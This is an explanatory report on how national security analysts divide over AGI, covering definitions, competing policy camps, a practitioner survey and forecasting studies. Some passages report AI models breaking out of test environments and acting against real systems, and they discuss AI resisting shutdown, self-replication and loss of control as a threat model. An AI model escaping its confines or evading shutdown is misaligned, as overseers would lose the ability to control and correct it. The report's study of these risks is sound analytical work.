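# What Divides AGI-Concerned and AGI-Skeptical National Security Analysts

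## The two camps and what they argue about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Since about 2023, national security analysts have argued over whether AGI is close enough, and dangerous or decisive enough, to justify reshaping policy now. Most of the published analysts are American. AGI-concerned analysts think AGI is likely enough within roughly a decade, and its consequences grave enough, that security policy should prepare for it. AGI-skeptical analysts doubt that AGI is near, that it is a useful planning concept, or that its effects would be sudden. Many still expect AI to matter greatly to armies and economies.

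### The terms

Authors define AGI differently. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), each contributor chose a definition, and the editors found four elements in most of them: the system performs valuable tasks, at or above human level, over a general range and with some autonomy. The disagreement is mostly about the range. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *AI* requires professional-level work across "multiple domains" without continuous human direction. Other writers require every domain, a much harder test that pushes back the expected date of AGI.

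Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in all or nearly all fields, but some papers use the word as a synonym for AGI, including Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence*. By September 2026, President Trump had also begun to say "super intelligence" where others say artificial intelligence. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), in Defense One, contrasted his usage with the phrase's original meaning. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted the term, although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. A Pentagon memo from late 2026 that mentions super intelligence may therefore be about ordinary software.

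Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, a government or a military. It usually lags well behind invention because users have to buy equipment, retrain staff and reorganize work. The length of that lag for AI is one of the camps' main disputes.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside effective human direction in ways people cannot readily correct. The dramatic version is a system that resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goal. It can also happen slowly, as people hand over one decision after another until nobody has the skill or access to take them back.

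### How the question reached security institutions

For years strategists could treat AGI as science fiction. A Marine Corps University essay describes policymakers rolling their eyes at AI futurists while early language models made gross errors of logic. Attitudes changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as each new generation of models became more capable and company heads began telling officials that AGI was close.

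*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2025), a skeptical article in Foreign Affairs, lists signs of Washington's interest in AGI. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Richard Blumenthal cited predictions that AGI was one to three years away. That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Days before the January 2025 inauguration, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Trump that AGI would come within his term. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon.

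Research institutes took up AGI at about the same time. RAND, the nonprofit that has advised the Pentagon since the early Cold War, set up a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which it funds from its own income and from donors including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both long concerned about risks from AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the initiative's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants work through an AI crisis in a meeting run by a simulated National Security Advisor. By November 2026 RAND had run at least 26 of these games on economic disruption alone (Sytsma, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) records a forum on AGI and national security held in the U.S. Capitol in September 2025. By October 2026 the White House had a Super Intelligence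 Force and an accord with six frontier developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

This means planners now have to take some position on when AGI will come, even if they decide the question deserves little time, though none of it is evidence about the timing.

### The concerned case: five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND gave the concerned camp its most useful framework in a February 2025 paper. Mitre had spent more than a decade in the Defense Department and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. He presented the argument to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that March.

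Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, called the pace of progress uncertain and hotly debated. He argued that the security community should plan for AGI even without knowing when it might arrive, because it is plausible and its consequences would be profound. He asked senators what the government would do if a leading lab announced a model that could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the best one percent of humans.

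1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive capability. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike," an attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind. He told a Pentagon-sponsored audience in June 2025, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that no such tool yet existed.

2. Systemic shifts in power. Here the change comes through wide adoption. As many militaries take up AGI, it could alter the balance between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, or between centralized and decentralized command. States that adapt well would gain influence over states that adapt badly.

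3. Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step to someone without training. Mitre granted that knowing how to build a weapon is a long way from building one. He added that advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers, and that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) may do some of the work.

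4. Artificial entities with agency. An AGI that programs well might break out of its confines and operate across the internet. If it is misaligned, meaning that it acts in ways its designers or operators did not intend, it could cause harm without anyone wishing it. Loss of control is the extreme case.

5. Instability on the way. States and companies racing toward AGI might stumble into conflict before anyone has it. What leaders believe about a rival's progress could matter as much as the progress itself, and a government that feared a rival's imminent wonder weapon might strike early.

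Mitre stressed that progress on one problem can worsen another. For instance, a crash program to get a wonder weapon before China would add to the instability. Spreading powerful models quickly to win the adoption contest would give more people access to the malicious mentor.

Mitre said only that each item on the list might happen, and he attached no probabilities. This limits his argument, because many dangers are "plausible and grave" and a planner cannot prepare for all of them. But his requests were modest. In the video that RAND published with the testimony, he said officials should understand the current technology, experiment with uses for it, and write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) similarly argued that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish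 or bearish on AI.

### The skeptical case, in two strengths

Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), and Kahn accept that AI is a very powerful invention but object to racing for AGI. They argue that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so a policy built around reaching it first is dubious. They also wrote in September 2025 that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent, citing weaknesses in the models of the day such as shallow reasoning, brittle generalization and a lack of long-term memory.

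Their third argument is about diffusion, and it would hold even if the models became transformative. Electricity took more than a century to get from Franklin's 1752 experiment to power outlets in most homes, and no single actor captured the market for it. Nikolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, but the American firm Ford was the first to dominate the car market, through better production. On this view, the United States could keep producing the best models and still fall behind countries that use AI better. Horowitz and Kahn thought China was closer to the right approach because it aims for industry to adopt AI widely by 2027 and for AI to become a kind of national infrastructure by 2030.

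They therefore advised the government to train public employees, modernize its data and computing, spend billions on procurement, and support university research. They did not want the pursuit of AGI to come at the expense of near-term adoption, though they did not tell officials to stop thinking about AGI.

The list of weaknesses described 2025 models, and later systems have weakened it more than the other arguments. By November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The complaint about definitions and the argument from diffusion do not depend on what models could do in 2025, and they also have support from outside the security field. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in a piece that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarized, that AGI is neither a clear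 nor an actionable threshold and that AI's impact will depend on long-term diffusion.

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, goes much further. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero."

Lindsay gives several reasons for his skepticism. He thinks forecasts that extrapolate exponential progress look precise but hide dubious assumptions about models and relationships. AGI stories are contradictory, with predictions of both order and chaos, perfect knowledge and total confusion, so anything seems to follow from them. Firms and defense contractors also profit from both the hopes and the fears. His deepest reason is philosophical, and draws on John Haugeland's 1979 claim, made about an earlier generation of AI, that computers do not care about anything. In Lindsay's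 view, a machine that cannot make moral or institutional commitments cannot supply the judgment about values, goals and meanings that is central to military decisions. Sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill gaps in data, but people still have to make those judgments.

Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is closer to what most authors call superintelligence. A malicious mentor or a cyber weapon would need far less capability than that, so some of the five problems could arise even if Lindsay is right about AGI as he defines it. His estimate also rests on an argument about what minds are, so better test scores would not change it much. He already grants that machines will outperform people at many specific tasks.

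In the near future, Lindsay worries about overconfidence in automation, long wars that AI fails to win, officers who lose the habit of reading and thinking, and a financial crisis if the AI boom collapses.

### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

Two labels are too few for the range of opinion. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025), a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, divided people who work on AI and national security into three groups and asked what each would have Washington do in its competition with China.

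| Group | What they expect | People Webster names | What they would have Washington do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI soon, with an enduring and probably permanent lead for the first country to get it | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk; Ben Buchanan among security specialists | Build data centers and power plants at speed, hoard advanced chips, put AGI ahead of other defense investments |
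| Marathoners | Uneven progress, sector by sector; no AGI by 2030 and possibly never | China specialists such as Elsa Kania, Kyle Chan and William Hannas; many Chinese technologists | Spread AI through the economy, control costs, favor running models over training them, work with allies and India |
| Skeptics | AGI decades away, if it comes at all; perhaps an investment bubble now | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Gary Marcus | Fund AI only where the benefit is indisputable, and buy ships and standoff weapons |

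Webster called marathoners the dominant group among experts in both countries, but he gave no count. He chose the marathoners' approach "for now" because it lets Washington speed up or slow down as evidence comes in. He thought the skeptics' approach was the riskiest because they have few hedges if they are wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn belong with the marathoners and also contrast a marathon with a sprint. Lindsay is among the strongest skeptics. Mitre fits none of the three groups. Unlike the skeptics, he wants the government to prepare for AGI, but he doesn't predict its arrival or call for an all-out race.

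Webster's scheme joins a forecast to a strategy, but people combine the two in other ways. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AI to manage most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027, but thinks the race itself invites disaster. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the real danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, so faster and more open progress might be safer. James Fearon doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and worries more about small groups gaining terrible weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats AGI as a serious prospect and warns against an all-out race for it.

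An author's employer is a poor guide to which camp they are in. Early in 2026, CFR asked six of its fellows about the year ahead (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Chris McGuire thought an "AI takeoff" of very rapid progress might be starting, while Horowitz thought superintelligence unlikely and wanted "adoption" to be the word of the year. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan (CNAS, 2025). A year later the center published *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), which takes no view on timing but assumes AGI is imminent or already here and works out what that would mean for the United States and China.

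### What both sides accept

Mitre, Predd and Horowitz were among the editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, which appeared in the same month as Horowitz and Kahn's article. The common ground is fairly wide:

- AI already matters to national security and will matter more. Lindsay, the most doubtful of these authors, says it has an important role in security organizations.
- Having the best model is not enough. Mitre told the Senate that adopting a new technology has mattered more in military history than inventing it first, and the work he cited for this was a book by Horowitz. CNAS likewise concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Sprinters are the exception here.
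- Government understands the technology too poorly. Mitre's first request and Horowitz and Kahn's literacy program are close to the same proposal.
- False beliefs about AI can do harm of their own. Mitre fears that a state will misjudge a rival's progress and act on the error. Lindsay lists miscalculation born of great expectations among his "normal" problems.
- Some thought about AGI is reasonable. The quarrel is over how much money, talent and attention should follow.

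### How practitioners' views spread

The best recent evidence on opinion inside the security community comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a California think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They sent 350 invitations, offered each respondent $150, and got 111 completed responses, 16 of them through interviews. Of the respondents, 87 percent serve or have served in the U.S. government, for a median of ten years. They include former under secretaries, retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials.

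The survey used a strict definition of an AGI-like system, requiring human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a system. The median best guess was 2032. About 63 percent expected AGI by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents said AGI would never lead to it. Most respondents also saw a real chance of losing control of AI, and most thought institutions were slow to respond.

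Several respondents rejected the whole exercise in their written comments. One did not think AGI and superintelligence were "useful constructs to inform policy." Another argued that the military can improve its AI without judging whether AGI is likely, a position close to Horowitz and Kahn's. Some suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. IST called these respondents a vocal minority but did not say how many there were.

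A median forecast of 2032 is consistent with the views of both the concerned camp and Webster's marathoners, who rule out AGI only before 2030. People who expect AGI at the same time can still disagree about what to do about it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a convenience sample with snowball recruitment, finding respondents through professional networks and suggestions from people who had already taken part. They acknowledge that this probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue, and 85 percent of respondents do work on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the work. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be made safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan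 and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample size was meant to keep the audience from leaning too far either way, but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who chose to answer.

If all 111 respondents answered the question about dates, about 89 of them expect AGI by 2035. That would be 25 percent of the 350 people invited if none of the 239 who did not respond agreed, and 94 percent if all of them did. The true share is surely somewhere between, but the survey data don't show where, and the people invited were not a representative sample of the security establishment.

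The individual forecasts are also rough. Seventeen respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent year earlier than their 50 percent year, and IST kept only their middle figure. Everyone in the sample was based in the United States. The last answers came in just before July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the first of several incidents that summer in which AI models broke out of their test environments and acted against real systems.

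The survey shows that expecting AGI in the early 2030s is no longer limited to AI companies, since dozens of people with long government careers expect it too. A planner can learn from this what views to expect from the people they deal with, but much less about whether those views are right. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but people who work on AI policy read those forecasts, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

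## Separating real disagreements from differences of wording and motive

The two camps' papers contain dozens of conflicting statements, most of which do not matter to policy decisions. The ones that do are cruxes, meaning claims that two people disagree about and that, if settled, would change what at least one of them concludes or recommends. For example, two analysts may disagree about whether a chatbot understands language, but if both would fund the same cyber defenses whatever the answer, that question is not a crux for the cyber budget.

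### The test

1. Write the recommendation as a choice between two things. Nobody can test "take AI seriously," but "spend the next billion on adoption before frontier development" is specific enough.
2. List the premises behind it, including any the author leaves unstated.
3. Reverse one premise, leave the rest alone, and ask whether the author would still give the same advice.
4. If the advice changes, check that the other side really denies the premise. When both sides accept it, it is important but it does not divide them.

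Unstated premises are the hardest to find. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the site Kritik Bakis, gives an example. People who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Neither group usually states its assumption.

### Two articles worked through

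Horowitz and Kahn advise Washington to adopt AI quickly and not to let the pursuit of AGI crowd that out. Two of their premises each support this advice on their own. The first is that superintelligence is not imminent, which would leave nothing close enough to race for, even if AGI would bring its benefits as soon as someone built it. The second is that even transformative models take effect through slow adoption, so the advice would hold even if superintelligence were three years away.

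An argument can have two premises that each support its conclusion independently. Reversing one premise at a time will miss this, so premises also need to be reversed in pairs. A dash for AGI makes sense only if AGI is close and being first would bring a large, lasting gain, either because the effects are sudden or because the leader can shut rivals out. Horowitz and Kahn deny both conditions. For a reader who already expects AGI within a few years, their case against a dash depends entirely on denying that being first would bring such a gain.

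Their other premises matter less. Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, racing to build it would still not be worthwhile if the benefits arrived slowly. If Beijing were racing toward AGI instead of stressing adoption, they could still call that a mistake. Their claim that Washington lags in computing and data management does matter, because a government that already used AI well would not need their program. But Mitre and most of the concerned camp accept that claim too.

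Chorev and Predd begin by arguing that leaders could see the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had not planned for the hardest form each crisis might take and had to scramble. They want plans for AI-driven crises that could come this decade. Their advice holds even if AGI probably won't arrive this decade, because it requires only that such a crisis be plausible. If the chance of AGI is close to zero, as Lindsay believes, they lose much of their case, but not all of it, because one danger they mention, a pandemic engineered with AI's help, might not require AGI.

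The case for planning now also assumes that warning time will be short. If a government had several years between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its serious effects, it could wait for that sign before planning. The slow diffusion that Horowitz and Kahn describe would usually provide those years. Both articles therefore depend on how long serious effects take to follow a new capability, which is unknown.

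| Article | Premise | If it were false | Crux? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | AGI is not close | Adoption still comes first while effects are slow | Not by itself |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Effects come through slow adoption | A dash could pay, if AGI is close | Yes, for readers who expect AGI soon |
| Horowitz and Kahn | The first to build AGI cannot shut others out | A dash could pay, if AGI is close | Yes, for readers who expect AGI soon |
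| Horowitz and Kahn | Nobody agrees what AGI is | Advice stands | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | China stresses adoption | Advice stands, with less urgency | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Washington uses AI poorly | The adoption program loses its purpose | No, both camps accept it |
| Chorev and Predd | AGI will probably come this decade | Advice stands | No |
| Chorev and Predd | A severe AI-driven crisis is plausible this decade | No need for plans yet | Yes with Lindsay, hardly with Horowitz and Kahn |
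| Chorev and Predd | Warning will be short | Governments can wait and see | Yes |
| Chorev and Predd | Planning takes little from other work | Depends on what it displaces | Yes |

A government could follow the advice in both articles at once. Horowitz and Kahn say officials should keep thinking about AGI, and they are arguing against people who want a crash program to build it.

The marks in the table apply only to these two articles. Timing is a crux for a commentator in Lawfare, who writes that merely delaying the expected date of superintelligence "changes the policy prescription."

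### The dispute over definitions

Lindsay calls definitions of AGI "all over the map." They run from human-level intelligence, through the kinds of thinking that matter economically, to a new form of life. Narayanan and Kapoor turn the same complaint into an argument about policy in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), which they published on their site AI Snake Oil. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a true milestone, because nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion and its effects were immediate. They think AGI would have neither property, and they find a flaw in each kind of definition:

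- Some definitions describe an effect on the world. OpenAI's from 2018 requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That depends on laws, workplaces and permissions as much as on the system, so nobody can check it until AI has spread.
- Others describe inner workings, such as whether a system understands causes or learns as people do. Researchers cannot observe these directly, and systems without them have passed stand-in tests such as the Turing test.
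- Most describe test scores. Developers can chase the scores without making anything useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should change nothing for businesses or policymakers.

That argument is only partly about words. Its conclusion also depends on the factual claims that AI takes decades to diffuse and that people can keep a capable system from gaining power, defined there as the ability to change its environment. If both claims are false, the arrival of such systems matters a great deal, whatever anyone calls them. The dispute over definitions therefore also involves the question about speed that divides the two articles above, as well as a question about control.

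A reader can separate disputes over wording from real disagreements by replacing "AGI" with the specific capability an argument depends on. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum did roughly this when they rejected definitions based on benchmarks and proposed looking for systems that automate large parts of research, work alone over long periods, or shape military outcomes. For example, one analyst might expect AGI in 2029 and another after 2045, but both might expect that an AI will be able to run a week-long intrusion into a defended network without help in 2028. If so, they agree about that danger and differ over what to call AGI.

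The case for concern can also be made without an identifiable threshold for AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable," but they still expect advanced AI to transform economies and militaries.

The definition of AGI matters for any treaty clause, spending plan or emergency power that takes effect "when AGI arrives", because officials need an event they can observe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection makes such a trigger unworkable, and they add that companies have enormous incentives to declare some system to be AGI. A trigger tied to a specific capability avoids most of this problem, but it still needs a test that developers cannot game.

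### The dispute over motive

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI tilts debates about how AI affects society. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives two examples. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an essay urging a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

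Skeptics also criticize the role of philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

Companies also profit from the case for adoption. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI signed a $249 million deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest. His argument is close to Horowitz and Kahn's and does not depend on AGI. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and wants to share American technology with the world. Rejecting every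 argument that someone profits from would leave few from either camp.

A speaker's motive affects how much weight their testimony deserves. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of AGI within three years at 20 percent, and a lab's chief executive then says it is close, citing results that outsiders cannot see. If the executive would say this 90 percent of the time whether or not it was true, the statement carries no information and the analyst should stay at 20 percent. If the executive would say it 90 percent of the time when it was true but only 60 percent of the time when it was false, the odds would rise by half and the estimate would go to about 27 percent. The estimate should not fall in either case, because self-interest can make a statement worthless as evidence but does not make it false.

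Funding should also affect how much weight a reader gives to the number of papers on a subject. A foundation that pays for ten reports on loss of control makes the subject more visible, but the number of reports is little evidence of the danger. When anyone can check the evidence for a premise, who funded the work doesn't settle whether the premise is true. A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, sensibly considers both motive and truth. He notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gains when people believe his forecasts, then grants some chance that Amodei is right and asks what would follow.

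### What happened when opponents looked for cruxes together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports the most thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, and eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years.

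For eight weeks the two groups read, argued on a private forum and held paired video calls in which each participant had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and researchers together produced about 250 ideas for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and the participants gave forecasts on the best of them.

| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
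|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Almost all the change in the median forecasts came from the concerned group, where six people lowered theirs. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. Each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group would have, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

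Rosenberg and colleagues ranked candidate cruxes by how much each possible answer would change a person's estimate, weighted by how likely that answer was. In their example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it does not, she would lower it to 15.7 percent. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must equal her current 20 percent. By the study's standards this was a good question for Alice, though it would move her estimate by only a few points.

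The best shared crux was the similar question of whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a body like it would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown "in the wild." The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median skeptic 1 percent. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If the answer were yes, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, still far below the concerned group's median of 20 percent.

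This is partly arithmetic, because a person with a 0.1 percent forecast cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it above 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* adds that people whose disagreement depended on one decisive question would probably disagree less to begin with.

The questions that mattered most to each side hardly overlapped. Skeptics would change their views most if other superforecasters changed theirs, or if a panel of superforecasters came to expect technology capable of causing extinction. Concerned participants would change their views most if leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI act as intended, grew less worried, or if major powers went to war. Neither four percent annual growth in the American economy nor a law requiring tests before release would change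 the view of the median member of either group.

Whether AI would solve novel math problems by 2030 was another weak crux. The median skeptic thought it 20 percent likely and the median concerned participant 10 percent, and learning that it had happened would barely have changed either side's forecast of catastrophe.

Most of the gap came from what the groups expected to happen after powerful AI arrives. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median forecast was 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned). The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Over a thousand years, their forecasts of some very bad outcome from AI were close, at 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent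 for the skeptics. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while the concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Skeptics also wanted demonstrations, whereas the concerned gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

None of the 22 participants was there as a security analyst, and extinction by 2100 is a more unusual question than most planners face. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The percentages should not be used to set a defense budget, but planners can use the method and keep in mind that weeks of good-faith argument may not produce agreement. Experience in academic research is a little more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent of scholars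 who had worked with an opponent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent called it complicated.

Later results have not shown that one side forecasts better, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

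### Where rivals have found common ground

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* are widely read works with opposed views. The first is a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. The second, by Narayanan and Kapoor, expects gradual change like that brought by electricity. In July 2025, writers from both sides met at a CSET workshop and spent two days looking for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years, but found none. With Nicholas Carlini, who convened the group, they set out eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

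Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors first defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work alone at least as well as top humans, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then, but that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be. They still disagreed about whether it was coming. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory without long feedback from the real world.

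The policy proposals pass the crux test. The group wants developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and wants whistleblowers protected. It wants governments to build the expertise to follow the industry and to watch for AI rapidly improving AI in secret. It also opposes giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems. An official could change their mind about whether strong AGI is near and still support all of these proposals, because both sides signed them while disagreeing on that question. The two sides still differ about alignment. The *AI 2027* group thinks ways of controlling AI other than alignment will fail as systems become superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to remain useful.

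Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A reader choosing between the two outlooks would learn more from watching for this than from another benchmark record, since both sides expected AI to beat the benchmarks.

RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for common ground in goals. It names two interdependent conditions for benefiting from AI: a way of living with AI in which humans keep meaningful agency, and a global security order stable enough for rivals to build that way of living. Yuan (2026), introducing the paper to Chinese readers for a Fudan University center, highlights its emphasis on keeping options open and its claim that Washington and Beijing share an interest in preserving their capacity for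 self-determination.

That could give diplomats a starting point. It helps less with the disagreement between concerned and skeptical analysts, because the opposing camps Yuan describes are people who want rapid AI advancement and people who see AI as an existential threat, and both expect AI to be enormously powerful. An analyst who doubts that AI will be so powerful could accept RAND's two conditions without changing any budget line. Two planners who endorse the conditions could still disagree about whether to train clerks to use AI or rehearse for a loss of control.

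## Reading the trend in AI capability

Analysts who think AGI is a few years away usually rely on trend extrapolation, which extends measured growth in computing power, algorithms or test performance into the future. Aschenbrenner brought the method to security readers with his June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that the forecast requires only a belief in straight lines on a graph. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a review in The New Atlantis, argued that he was quite possibly wrong but worth heeding, partly because his argument is so straightforward.

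### From chips to abilities

1. Physical compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. Aschenbrenner used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 2019, and GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ in 2023. Over the longer run, he put growth at half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold.

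2. Algorithmic efficiency is the saving from better methods, meaning how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, efficiency also grew about threefold a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

3. Effective compute is the product of the two. If a lab uses ten times the arithmetic and its methods are ten times as efficient, effective compute rises a hundredfold. Two threefold annual gains multiply to roughly tenfold a year.

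4. The last step goes from effective compute to abilities. Aschenbrenner observed that models had improved reliably with every tenfold increase. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and expected a similar increase in effective compute to produce another jump of that size. On top of this he added "unhobbling," his word for removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a model tools or having it work through a problem in stages.

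| | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times "very likely," 1,000 times "plausible" |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 30,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000 times at the best guess for algorithms |

Aschenbrenner's main forecast was a further 100,000-fold increase. If his best guess for algorithmic progress is right, reaching that figure requires the compute growth he called plausible, because the growth he called very likely would give only a 10,000-fold increase.

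The first three steps are accounting with rough data. The fourth is much weaker because nobody has a unit for measuring "high schooler" as a level of ability. Researchers have found that a model's performance improves at a predictable rate as its size, data and compute grow, but these scaling laws don't predict which jobs a model will be able to do.

### How the 2024 forecast has done

The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so part of it can't be judged yet. Aschenbrenner was right that progress would continue, that chatbots would become agents able to carry out long tasks, and that unhobbling would matter. Unhobbling mattered more than his method could have shown.

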